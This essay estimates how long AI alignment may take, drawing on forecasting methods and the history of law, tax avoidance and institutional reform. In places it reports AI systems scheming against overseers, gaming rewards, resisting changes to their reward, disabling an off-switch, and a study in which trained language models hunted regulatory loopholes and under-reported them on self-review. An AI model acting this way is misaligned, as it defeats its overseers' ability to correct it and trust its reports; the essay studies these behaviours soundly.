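The table applies Davidson's method to alignment and gives the chance of success within ten years. The starting date, which changed Laplace's answer almost fourfold, makes little difference in the lower rows. If *b* is 99, a project had an 80 per cent chance of failing for its first 25 years, so the lack of success since 2001 is only weak evidence that alignment is very hard. A forecast of 3 per cent comes almost entirely from a prior belief that such problems usually take centuries.

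The forecast now depends mostly on the choice of *b*, which takes judgement. A constant yearly chance of 1 in 170 would resolve half of all conjectures in about 118 years, but a prior with *b* at 169 has a median of 169 years, because it allows for the problem being much harder than average. Setting *b* to 100 instead, to match the 100-year half-life, raises the forecast for a field that began in 2001 from 4.9 to 7.4 per cent. For AGI, Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most informative class and conjectures the least, despite the better data on conjectures. For a settled theory of alignment, the order should arguably be reversed, since such a theory would resemble a proof more than a product.

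The conjecture data also come from mathematics that people did without AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain functions can be undone. The rate at which human mathematicians resolved conjectures is probably too low for forecasting the next ten years of mathematics. Whether it is also too low for alignment depends on how much of the research AI can do.

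### Belief spread over orders of magnitude

Counting effort instead of years avoids the problem of choosing a starting date, because decades in which almost nobody worked on alignment add almost nothing to the total. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt developed an effort-based method for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Examples include nuclear fusion, the Goldbach conjecture and writing a concrete description of human values.

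Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that researchers solve it once they have spent *D* units of effort, with no partial solution before then. A forecaster who cannot tell whether *D* is nearer 10,000 person-years or a million should give similar weight to each tenfold range. This belief is a uniform distribution over the logarithm of *D*, between the lowest and highest plausible difficulty. Before work starts, each doubling of effort within that range therefore has the same chance of solving the problem.

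Suppose that the difficulty of alignment lies between 1,000 and 10 million person-years. That range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25 per cent chance of containing the answer. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the effort so far at very roughly 10,000 person-years, without success. This rules out the first factor of ten and leaves three, each now with a chance of one in three. If *z* is the effort already spent and *y* the top of the box, then

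chance of success before total effort reaches *Z* = log(*Z*/*z*)/log(*y*/*z*).

Doubling the total to 20,000 person-years gives a chance of log 2/log 1,000, or about 10 per cent. Raising it tenfold to 100,000 gives 33 per cent.

These results are fairly robust to errors in the inputs. The same source puts past effort at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, and across that range the chance of success from doubling that effort stays between 9 and 12 per cent. Lowering the top of the box to a million person-years raises the chance to 15 per cent, and raising the top to 100 million lowers it to 7.5. Laplace's rule, applied to effort measured in small units, would give 50 per cent for any doubling. The box gives a lower figure because it gives weight to the possibility that the problem needs a hundred or a thousand times the effort spent so far.

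The box also assumes that the problem is certainly solvable by the time effort reaches the top of the range. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the result by the probability of this. If that probability is 70 per cent, doubling the effort has a 7 per cent chance of success and a tenfold increase has a 23 per cent chance. Davidson makes a similar allowance for AGI. Someone who in 2001 gave alignment a 20 per cent chance of being impossible, and otherwise set *b* to 99, should now put that chance at 24 per cent. This allowance lowers their forecast for the next ten years from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent.

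To convert effort into years, the forecaster needs to know how fast the field will grow. If total effort rises by 20 per cent a year, it grows about sixfold in ten years and the box gives a 26 per cent chance of success. If the field instead stops growing and adds as many person-years each year as it did in the most recent year, the chance is 14 per cent.

### When success has no date

All these formulas need a moment at which the problem counts as solved, and even mathematics does not always provide one. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, on which 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and the entries changed only because someone had rediscovered or verified the answer. The list's curator, Thomas Bloom, also had to decide what some of the vaguer problems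 meant before anyone could say whether they were solved.

Alignment research may never reach a distinct moment of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the goal of a research programme run by AI as an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly working against the people who oversee it. Producing a trustworthy estimate involves tasks that are themselves difficult to check. This is a problem for Cotton-Barratt's inference from past failure, which is valid only if researchers would have recognised success. If adequate methods already exist and nobody can confirm it, the formulas treat the lack of a recognised solution as evidence of difficulty when it is partly evidence of poor tests. They then understate the chance of having a solution. Because confirmation takes additional time, they also overstate the chance of knowing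 that a solution works, which is the probability someone needs when deciding whether to build a dangerous system.

The error also depends on what counts as the endpoint. If the methods used on two generations of chatbots since 2016 count as successes, there have been two in ten years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one more in the next ten, compared with 50 per cent if there had been none. That estimate is far too high if the next generation is harder to align than the last two. For upkeep, which has no endpoint, the formulas' results are meaningless.

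### What partial progress changes

The formulas account for the research being unfinished, but not for how much of it is done. If the guess in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is right and the work is 10 to 20 per cent done, the total would be between 50,000 and 100,000 person-years. The box gives a 10 per cent chance of finishing by 20,000 person-years, which would then be impossible, and only a 33 per cent chance of finishing by 100,000, which would be almost certain.

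Progress on part of a problem can be misleading. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty, so that answering the others helps very little. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the field has little evidence against a difficulty on the scale of the Apollo programme. If the hard part is aligning systems that people cannot evaluate, good results on today's chatbots leave most of the problem unsolved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes the opposite view, that safety work in most fields consists of adding layers of precautions and seldom depends on a single discovery. If alignment is similar, the layers already finished count towards the total work needed.

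A forecaster who can confidently rule out success in the near future should adjust the forecast to reflect that. Davidson's method treats the ruled-out years as if they had already passed without success. With *b* at 99 and a start in 2001, ruling out the next five years reduces the chance of success within ten years from 7.5 to 3.7 per cent.

Research that must proceed in steps raises a related difficulty. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's framework, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and called the approach useless. Davidson had conceded that research is not really a series of independent trials, but argued that the forecasts depend mainly on the chosen inputs. Davidson simulated a project of ten sequential steps, holding fixed the chance of finishing within a century. The project's yearly chance of success began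 very low and overtook the simple formula's only after about 50 years. If alignment is like this and began in 2001, the formula is too optimistic about the next ten years. If it began in 1960, the formula may be slightly too pessimistic, though only for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain.

AGI forecasts show how much it can matter to leave out evidence of progress. Davidson's report gave a central estimate of 8 per cent for the chance of AGI by 2036, and a high estimate of 18 per cent. The AI Futures Project, which uses evidence about what AI systems can already do, now gives roughly even odds of AI even more capable than AGI before 2028. Davidson had presented the 8 per cent as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence. Alignment researchers have no equally good measure of progress, so their forecasts stay closer to the starting point.

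### Years of unequal effort

The calendar formulas give 1965 and 2025 equal weight as years without a solution. Hardly anyone worked on alignment in 1965, so counting from 1960 makes the problem look harder than the record justifies. The formulas are also based on the next ten years containing no more work per year than the last 66, which further underestimates the chance of a solution if the field is growing.

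Davidson's remedy is to define a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far. A field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, which Davidson took to be the usual pace, gets the same forecast as under the calendar formula, and a faster-growing field gets a higher probability. For AGI, with the number of researchers growing at about 11 per cent a year, the change raised the central estimate from about 4 to about 8 per cent.

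Counting effort instead overestimates the chance of success when some steps have to wait for others. If a company ran 120,000 copies of an AI system, each as productive as a human alignment researcher, they would do 10,000 person-years of work in one month and double the historical total. By the method in the box, they would have a 10 per cent chance of solving alignment in that month and a one in three chance within nine months. But if solving alignment requires even a few year-long experiments that each depend on the last, the true chance over those nine months is zero. Davidson acknowledges that the 1 per cent definition leaves out the benefits of spreading research over time.

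Differences in effort between years matter most when the count starts in antiquity. Davidson considers the argument that people have tried to automate their work since society began, so the count for AGI should start in 5000 BC. The same argument could be made about attempts to make powerful agents behave well. If *b* is 99 and every year since then counts as a full trial, alignment has a 0.14 per cent chance of success in the next ten years. Davidson instead weights the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which makes the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern ones. Using those weights for alignment raises the chance to between 2.5 and 3.1 per cent. Both estimates assume that people who made rules for one another were working on the same problem as alignment researchers.

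## Law as a long attempt to specify acceptable behaviour

That assumption is most plausible for law, because for more than four thousand years lawmakers have written rules for how people may behave, and some people have always had reasons to get round them.

Law shapes behaviour through rules, interpretation, enforcement and amendment. In an example adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a town council bans vehicles from a park. A court has to decide whether a child's scooter is a vehicle. A warden fines people who drive in anyway, which deters others. When the ban keeps an ambulance out, the council amends it.

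An AI developer goes through similar steps. The developer writes a reward function or a set of principles, and training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The system then meets situations the developer didn't anticipate, and the developer retrains it if it handles them badly. The system that circled for points in the boat race followed its scoring rule exactly, much as a taxpayer who uses a loophole follows the tax code.

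*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) applies to AI two handicaps that Hart thought every lawmaker has. The first is ignorance of fact. A council making rules for a park cannot list every machine that somebody might bring in, especially those not yet invented. The second is indeterminacy of aim. Until electric scooters appeared, the council had no view on how much peace and quiet it would give up for them. Better forecasting would reduce the ignorance, but it cannot reveal an aim that nobody has formed. Even a specification that was complete when written would therefore go out of date as people formed views on new things.

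### From clay tablets to civil codes

The oldest surviving law code, from the Sumerian city of Ur around 2100 BC, lists wrongs with a fine or other punishment for each. Hammurabi's code, from Babylon around 1750 BC, has some 280 provisions in the same style. If a house collapses and kills its owner, for example, the builder must die. These lists set penalties for particular wrongs but gave judges no instructions for other cases. Babylonian court records rarely cite Hammurabi's code, so many historians doubt that judges treated it as binding.

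Rome's Twelve Tables, from about 450 BC, put the law where citizens could consult it, but claimants had to match the wording exactly. The jurist Gaius, writing some six centuries later, describes a man who sued over his felled vines and lost because he said "vines" in court instead of "trees", the word used in the Tables. Other Romans exploited the wording. One provision, probably meant to restrain abusive fathers, freed a son whose father had sold him three times, and fathers who wanted to free a son began to stage three sham sales. Later, a magistrate called the praetor could grant new remedies in a yearly edict, so the law could adapt without anyone rewriting the Tables. In AD 533 the emperor Justinian tried to settle the law permanently. His commissioners condensed centuries of legal writing into one Digest, and he banned commentaries on it, but he kept issuing new laws for the rest of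 his reign.

In England, the royal judges of Henry II (1154–1189) began to build a common law for the whole country out of decisions in individual disputes. Later judges came to treat earlier decisions as guides, which made outcomes more predictable. But a claimant whose complaint fitted none of the standard forms had no remedy. By the fifteenth century such claimants were petitioning the king's chancellor, who decided by conscience. This filled gaps but made outcomes less predictable, and the lawyer John Selden joked in the seventeenth century that justice might as well vary with the length of the chancellor's foot. Parliament did not merge the chancellor's court with the common law courts until the 1870s.

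Some Enlightenment legislators hoped to foresee every case. The Prussian code of 1794 had more than 17,000 provisions, and judges were supposed to send doubtful points to a commission instead of interpreting the text. The French Civil Code of 1804, with fewer than 2,300 articles, made it an offence for a judge to refuse to decide a case because the law did not cover it. The French code is still in force, though heavily amended. Germany replaced the Prussian code's private law in 1900 with a much shorter code that relies on general terms such as "good faith".

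Prussia came closer than most states to attempting a complete specification, and its successors did not try again. Much of the lasting improvement in law since Hammurabi has been in methods for deciding unforeseen cases.

### Why contracts have gaps

A private agreement covers far less than the laws of a society, yet people still leave gaps in it. A contract with no gaps, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would specify what the agent (the person doing the work) receives for every action in every possible situation. Just twenty yes-or-no circumstances combine into more than a million situations. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement does not state that the seller is excused if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that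 the buyer need not pay for rotten peas, though the parties intend both exceptions.

People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to imagine some circumstances and find that others take too much effort to think through. They also leave out terms that a court could not verify. They leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide with better information. Most of these reasons also apply to AI, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Bargaining carries over less well, because a party to a contract may keep quiet about a gap that favours it, whereas designers do not bargain with today's machines over their rewards.

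Commerce works despite the gaps in contracts because legal and social norms help fill them. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot with the same reward knocks it over. The worker knows that the contract has implied terms, which courts enforce with damages and other people enforce with dismissal, criticism and bad references. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

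They think copying a community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they do not propose it. Whether the machine should spare the vase depends on the situation. Breaking it may be acceptable if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. The machine therefore must be able to work out what the people around it would accept.

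Researchers would then need to build a general skill at reading norms, which could exist by some particular date, rather than a complete list of norms, which nobody can finish. Current language models have learned much of this skill from text, and one that steered the robot would probably avoid the vase. However, a system that can recognise a norm may still break it when the reward favours doing so. The prospect of dismissal helps deter the worker from breaking norms, but whether machines have any equivalent is a separate question.

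Contract theory also suggests that adding a precise term to a contract can make the overall result worse. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A flat salary can work better. Similarly, engineers may have to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed because they cannot reliably reward it for being considerate to other drivers. A developer therefore cannot measure progress by counting the terms in a specification.

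When parties renegotiate a contract, the first contract sets the position from which they bargain over the second, and an agent may need to be paid to accept the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful AI system might likewise resist a change to its original reward. Lawmakers can leave gaps in a law only because they can still amend it later.

### Judges and language models

Caputo compares alignment with how judges decide cases, rather than with contracts. A judge with a new case starts from the statutes, looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. If several extensions fit, the judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy and gives reasons. The decision then becomes a precedent for later judges. Similarly, a language model extends patterns in its training data. Where the most likely continuation would be harmful, such as a recipe for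 anthrax, alignment training steers the model towards another. Caputo concludes that jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide, has the same structure as alignment and that each field can learn from the other.

Caputo compares two methods of alignment to two theories of judging. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers train a model to follow written principles. This resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should decide hard cases by the moral principles that best fit and justify the existing law. Other researchers give models decided examples, which is closer to Cass Sunstein's account of judges reasoning by analogy from case to case. Judges who disagree about moral theory can often agree that one case is like another, so courts have never had to wait for philosophers to settle moral theory. Alignment researchers who work from cases might also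 be able to make progress before it is settled.

One important difference is that precedent obliges judges to follow some decisions they think are wrong, whereas training only makes some outputs more likely than others. Judges also publish reasons that a higher court can check. Kolt and colleagues would like AI systems to justify their decisions similarly, but concede that current methods of explaining a model's outputs are often unreliable.

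Kolt and colleagues see three uses for law in alignment. It can supply rules for AI systems to obey, methods for interpreting those rules, and models for relationships of trust, such as an agent's duty of loyalty. They point out that law becomes more complete as precedents accumulate. AI developers' specifications have traditionally been short, with few worked examples, though they are getting longer.

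*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) makes the bolder claim that law already contains well-developed solutions in a form that machines can learn from. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500 race, and the best available room costs $1,000. Under the law of agency, the assistant owes loyalty to the user, so it should not pick a worse room that earns its developer a higher commission. Contract law offers ways to infer from past bookings and common practice whether the user would prefer a cheaper room in the next city. Criminal law forbids blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

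If Boeglin is right, the age of law is good news, because alignment researchers could build on centuries of work without having to repeat it. But statutes and cases contain a great deal about what an agent should do and very little about how to make a neural network do it, so using them may shorten the normative half of the research but not the technical half.

### Tax avoidance and its repair

Tax law is a good example of rules being tested, because every taxpayer has a motive to look for gaps. Tax avoidance means paying less than lawmakers intended while keeping within the wording of the law, unlike evasion, which is illegal. PCT Online's *Tax Avoidance*, a chapter in a handbook for British practitioners, describes avoidance as being as old as taxation.

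Medieval English landowners owed dues when an heir inherited. Many avoided them by transferring land to friends, who held it for the family's "use", so that legally nobody had inherited. In 1536 Henry VIII got Parliament to pass the Statute of Uses, which treated the family as the owner. Lawyers responded by creating a second use on top of the first. The courts at first refused to recognise the second use, but by the middle of the seventeenth century the chancellor's court was enforcing it, and it developed into the modern trust. Parliament ended this form of avoidance in 1660 by abolishing most of the dues.

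The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Hacking the Tax Code*, compares tax law with software. Drafting mistakes are bugs, loopholes are exploitable bugs, and thousands of lawyers and accountants are paid to search for them. Unlike software companies, legislatures have no routine for issuing patches quickly. A mistake in the US tax act of December 2017 gave some bereaved military families unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Although everyone agreed that it was a mistake, Congress took two years to correct it. Tax officials can act faster. The same act capped a deduction for property taxes, and some taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying the next year's tax early. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disallowed most of these early deductions five days after the act became law.

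Other loopholes remain open so long that they become normal practice, and some gain official approval after lobbying. Schneier adds that lobbyists get certain tax breaks written into the law deliberately. An old loophole is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers couldn't close it, since they may not have wanted to.

Courts can also repair tax law by asking what a provision was for. In *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1935, Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within a week, which matched the statutory definition of a reorganisation. In the court below, Judge Learned Hand wrote that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low. Fuller notes in *The Intent to Avoid Tax* that people who quote this line usually have to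 add that the taxpayer lost. Hand also compared a statute to a melody, which is more than its notes. The Supreme Court agreed with him. Its test, which *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes, was whether what Gregory did, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended".

Britain's highest court took the opposite approach in the same year. It let the Duke of Westminster cut his tax by paying his gardener under a deed instead of a wage, because the judges would look only at the legal form. The court began to consider purpose in 1981, and in 2013 Parliament enacted a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the benefit of an abusive arrangement even if it satisfies every specific provision. Congress had written the American courts' anti-avoidance doctrine into statute in 2010, and a European Union directive required member states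 to have a general rule from 2019. In both Britain and the United States, more than seventy years passed between the leading case and the general statute. These statutes have not ended avoidance. New Zealand has had a general rule in some form since 1878, and its courts still hear avoidance cases.

In legal terms, a general anti-avoidance rule is a standard, despite its name. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves more of the decision to a judge afterwards. With a speed limit, careful drivers know what is allowed, but everyone also knows exactly how fast they can go without a fine. A standard makes the limit uncertain, both for people who want to go right up to it and for honest people who want to stay well within it.

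Rules and standards also differ in how much work they take. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 days of work to draft and one day to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 days to draft and ten to apply. The rule takes less work overall once there are more than 100 cases. This is one reason tax systems have detailed rules for common transactions, such as wages, and use standards for rare, contrived ones. This approach would be harder to sustain if AI advisers produced thousands of slightly different contrived transactions, unless AI also reduced the work of judging them.

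In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell states a "loophole principle", which holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring about some condition, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that prevent it. For example, a robot forbidden to disable its off-switch could surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Russell draws the principle from tax law, which people have tried and failed for thousands of years to write without loopholes, and expects that societies with many such machines would need hundreds of new laws a day. Russell thinks a better solution is a machine that wants to defer to people, like a taxpayer who wants to pay. *If We Succeed* (2022) proposes building AI systems that are uncertain about people's true objectives, since nobody can specify those objectives completely and correctly.

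The history of tax law supports Russell's point about prohibitions. It is weaker evidence about law as a whole, because Gregory complied with the statute's wording and still lost. Russell's alternative, making a machine that wants to defer, is an unsolved research problem, and tax history doesn't help us estimate how long it will take to solve.

### A simulated contest between loopholes and patches

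In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of this contest in 72 regulatory environments. Thirty-two recreated real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. For another 20, an AI system drafted regulations around planted loopholes and human annotators refined them. The last 20 moved those regulations into fictional worlds.

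In each environment, a language model read the regulation and the scoring scheme and proposed strategies. A second model simulated the consequences and scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring strategies more likely. The first model was not told to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited one, the system patched the regulation with a written prohibition, and training continued under the tighter rules.

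On average, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the real loopholes that authorities had closed, and 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. Four other models rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent. Penalties up to twenty times as heavy in the scoring scheme delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes.

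Patches closed particular loopholes but did not end the search for new ones. When the team extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical environments, the best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the last round. Later strategies often worked the same way as earlier ones and merely fitted the new wording better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that prohibited the visible result without addressing the underlying mechanism.

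The model probably found part of the 61 per cent from memory, because language models train on news reports and policy documents, which had described the historical loopholes. The same model without the extra training found 54 per cent of them when the researchers sampled many answers. In the invented environments, where memory should help less, the trained model found about 52 per cent of the planted loopholes, and simpler methods did as well or better. The model evidently had much of its ability to find loopholes before the extra training.

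The result about patching is also narrow, because the patches dealt with one strategy at a time and the simulation had no court that could reject a strategy that complied with the regulation but defeated its purpose. The simulation resembles a tax system in which Gregory would have won. Liu and colleagues say they did not test human expert review or monitoring after deployment, and they present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage.

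The experiment does show how fast the search has become. Congress took two years to correct its mistake about military families. At that rate, a hundred rounds of amendment would take two centuries, but the simulation completed them within a training run.

### Endless work or good enough

If the endpoint is a specification without loopholes, lawmakers have been trying for more than four thousand years without reaching it, and a pessimist can fairly count law as an unfinished case. However, that time is a poor measure of the difficulty, because new things to regulate, such as electric scooters, kept appearing. People also left many gaps on purpose, either to let judges decide later or because somebody profited from them. Nobody knows how many fewer loopholes there would be if lawmakers had spent all that time trying to close them.

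On the optimistic reading, law has long worked well enough without being complete. For years, the IRS has estimated that Americans pay roughly 85 per cent of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. That figure slightly overstates how well the law works, because it leaves out tax that people legally avoid. Still, the government collects most of its revenue, and people who have never read a contract to the end buy and sell every day. On this reading, a forecaster should ask how long a country takes to acquire law that is good enough, which depends on its courts and officials as well as its statutes.

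Whether law stays good enough depends partly on how fast people find loopholes and how fast lawmakers close them. If the two processes are steady,

average number of open loopholes = number found per year × years taken to close each one.

As an invented example, if people found ten loopholes a year and each took two years to close, about 20 would be open at any time. If AI raised the number found to 1,000 a year and repairs still took two years, about 2,000 would be open. Keeping the number at 20 would require closing each loophole in about a week. The 2017 IRS ruling shows that an official who can act alone can close a loophole that quickly. Russell suggests that the number has stayed manageable so far because people mostly leave loopholes alone, since they either understand the moral principle behind the law or lack the ingenuity to find the gap.

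For alignment researchers who aim at one-generation methods, the repair time is more useful than the age of law. Repairs have taken anywhere from days for an official ruling to decades for a general anti-avoidance statute. Developers can retrain a model much faster than Congress can pass an act, so patching may keep up as long as they notice the failures and can still correct them. The equation treats every loophole as equally bad, which is tolerable for tax, where a government that loses revenue one year can change the law the next, but wrong for an AI system that could do irreversible harm through a single gap. Four thousand years of law offer little guidance on how long it takes to get a rule right the first time, because lawmakers have nearly always been able to amend their rules.

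## How long institutions and social norms take to change

Lawmakers can tolerate gaps in the law only if courts and officials handle them sensibly and most people behave decently where no law applies. Both conditions take time to develop. Courts and civil services are institutions, meaning lasting systems of rules and enforcement. Ordinary decency depends largely on social norms, the unwritten rules that people follow because others follow them and expect them to. The speed at which institutions and norms change matters to anyone who hopes that regulators, company practices or public expectations will help keep AI systems behaving acceptably. Estimates of how long such changes take range from a morning to several thousand years, mostly because people measure different things.

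### Four levels of change

The economist Oliver Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorts social arrangements into four levels by how fast they change. Customs, traditions and religious norms, at the top, change over centuries or millennia. Below them are formal rules such as constitutions and property law, where major changes take decades or centuries. The third level is how people organise particular dealings, such as whether a carmaker builds its own engines or buys them under a long contract. Firms reconsider these choices every one to ten years, often when a contract or a machine is due for renewal. At the bottom, prices and quantities adjust more or less continuously. Each level constrains the one below, but lower levels also influence higher ones over long periods.

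Efforts to make AI behave well fall on several of these levels. A developer can change its model testing within a year. Liability law for AI companies is one of the formal rules, and people's sense of which decisions a machine should never make is one of the customs. If success requires all of these to change, it will take as long as the customs take to change, but their slowness matters much less if better company practice is enough.

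Williamson offers these time scales as rough orders of magnitude, not measurements, and admits at the start of the article that economists are "still very ignorant about institutions". Formal rules can change much faster than usual after a civil war, a military occupation or a financial crisis, but such opportunities are rare and reformers often fail to use them well. Without one, even a determined effort is slow. For example, Williamson considered the European Union to be still in its early stages after fifty years.

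### The World Bank's estimates

The best-known attempt to put numbers on institutional reform appears in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* (2011), which is about countries that suffer repeated violence. It lists how many years the fastest reformers of the twentieth century supposedly took to reach a basic standard of government. Three of its six measures are these:

| Measure | At the pace of the 20 fastest countries | At the pace of the single fastest country to cross the threshold |
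|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 41 years | 17 years |
| Government effectiveness | 36 years | 13 years |
| Control of corruption | 27 years | 16 years |

The World Bank concluded that reform "takes a generation", and that even the fastest countries needed 15 to 30 years to get from Haiti's condition to Ghana's. It meant this partly as encouragement, since a generation is quick by historical standards.

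However, the durations in the table are extrapolations, as Pritchett and de Weijer (2010) explain in *Fragile States*, the table's background paper. The 41-year figure for rule of law is based on ratings from only 1996 to 2008. Fragile states, whose governments cannot or will not carry out basic functions, had an average rule-of-law rating of −1.22 in 2008, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Pritchett and de Weijer set the threshold at 0.5, so the average fragile state had 1.72 points to gain. The 20 countries that had improved fastest since 1996 had gained about 0.042 points a year, and at that rate gaining 1.72 points would take 41 years.

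The column for the fastest country uses the same arithmetic but includes only countries that crossed the threshold. For regulatory quality, which the Bank left out of its table, that country was Romania. It rose from −0.24 to 0.53 in twelve years while preparing to join the European Union. At that pace, the average fragile state would need 25 years. Iraq improved more than twice as fast, but it rose only from −2.94 to −1.09 and stayed below the threshold. The 25-year estimate therefore assumes that a state in far worse condition than Romania could match Romania's pace for twice as long.

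Both columns describe exceptional cases, because Pritchett and de Weijer chose the countries by how much they had improved. Some of the 20 were recovering from a disaster, and others may have had an unusually good twelve years. At the average pace of countries that were not fragile, the same calculation gives 2,646 years for government effectiveness and 4,168 for control of corruption. It gives no figure for rule of law, because the average country had not improved. None of these figures is a forecast. The largest ones come from dividing by a rate of improvement close to zero, and a slightly different set of years could have turned 4,168 into 400 or infinity.

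Pritchett and de Weijer wanted to show aid agencies that plans to build a working state in three to five years were "wishful thinking". An upper limit on the speed of reform is enough to show that. It is less useful for learning how long reform normally takes, and the 41-year figure is not an estimate of the typical duration.

The ratings also measure a country's position relative to others, because the organisation that compiles them resets the world average to zero every year (Pritchett 2025, *Exits from the Four-lane Highway to National Development*). If every government improved equally, no score would change and every entry in the table would be infinity. Pritchett doesn't think this explains the lack of progress, because a similar index without the annual reset shows a slight decline.

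Averages also hide how much a country's institutions can improve or decay within a decade. According to Brookings' *Governance Matters 2010* (2010), nearly a third of countries changed significantly on at least one of six governance measures in that time, but about as many got worse as got better.

### Why many states make no progress

*The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) combines three sets of ratings to score how well 102 developing countries carry out their own policies. The scale runs from 0, roughly the level of Somalia, to 10, roughly that of Singapore. Forty-nine countries had weak or very weak capability, and 36 of those had been getting worse since 1996. Of the 13 that were improving, only three were on course to reach "strong" capability, a little above the level of Uruguay, in less than 90 years. All three had rebounded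 from very low scores, and two had since begun to decline.

Progress was also slow before 1996. Guatemala scored 3.43 in 2012, after 173 years of independence. If it began at 2.5, about the lowest score at which a state reliably holds together, it has gained roughly 0.005 points a year, and at that pace it would become strong in 2584. Andrews and colleagues call this condition a capability trap, in which the government cannot do what its citizens ask of it and repeating the same reforms does not help.

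India shows that these extrapolations can go badly wrong. Its score fell between 1996 and 2012, so extrapolating that trend implied that it would never become strong. Pritchett later found that India gained 0.75 points a year on a 100-point scale between 2012 and 2022, a pace that would bring it to the level of today's rich countries by 2050. A different mix of ratings may explain some of the difference, but an estimate that changes this much after one more decade of data is a poor guide to the distant future.

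One explanation for capability traps is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the form of a capable one without its function. The term comes from biology, where some harmless flies look and sound like bees, so predators leave them alone. Similarly, a police force can have ranks, uniforms and an organisation chart without enforcing the law. Pritchett and de Weijer argue that copying is the safest strategy wherever nobody measures results. Donors and ministers approve of reforms that look like best practice elsewhere, while an official who tries something unfamiliar takes a risk and cannot prove that it works. The copy therefore survives and takes the place of a working organisation that might have developed. Pritchett and de Weijer present this as a plausible mechanism and concede that they have not proved that copying does harm.

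There is better evidence that institutions with the same written policy can differ widely in how well they carry it out. Andrews and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers posted ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries. An international postal convention requires all of them to return such letters within 30 days, so the written policy was the same everywhere. The researchers allowed 90 days, and in that time Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned every letter, while 25 countries, including Egypt, Ghana and Honduras, returned none. The poorest quarter of countries returned fewer than one in ten.

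An institution's formal features can change very quickly. On a widely used scale of democracy from −10 to 10, Bangladesh rose by 11 points between 1990 and 1991 and fell by 12 between 2006 and 2007, because the score partly reflects whether a country is holding elections. Reform will therefore seem short if it is timed to a new law or first election, but may take very long if it is timed to when public services work in practice. Similarly, an AI company could publish a safety policy within weeks without giving anyone the power to stop a launch.

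### Norms that people follow because others do

A custom can last for centuries and still disappear quickly, which Williamson's time scales might not lead us to expect. This happens because many norms are conventions, which each person follows because everyone else does. Nobody gains by changing alone, even if the whole group would be better off changing together.

Driving is the simplest example. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a Sunday morning in September 1967, four years after parliament approved the change. Each driver could count on all the others to switch that day. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a religious party once told the pious to keep to the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

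Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) uses this idea to explain the end of foot-binding in China. From about the age of six, a girl had her toes bent under and her feet tightly bandaged to keep them about four inches long. Binding was agonising, left women lame, and may have killed one girl in ten. Many parents who thought it useless did it anyway, because they expected no respectable family to accept a daughter-in-law with natural feet. China's Manchu rulers banned the practice in 1665 and again in 1847. Both bans failed, probably because a family that obeyed had no reason to expect its neighbours to do the same.

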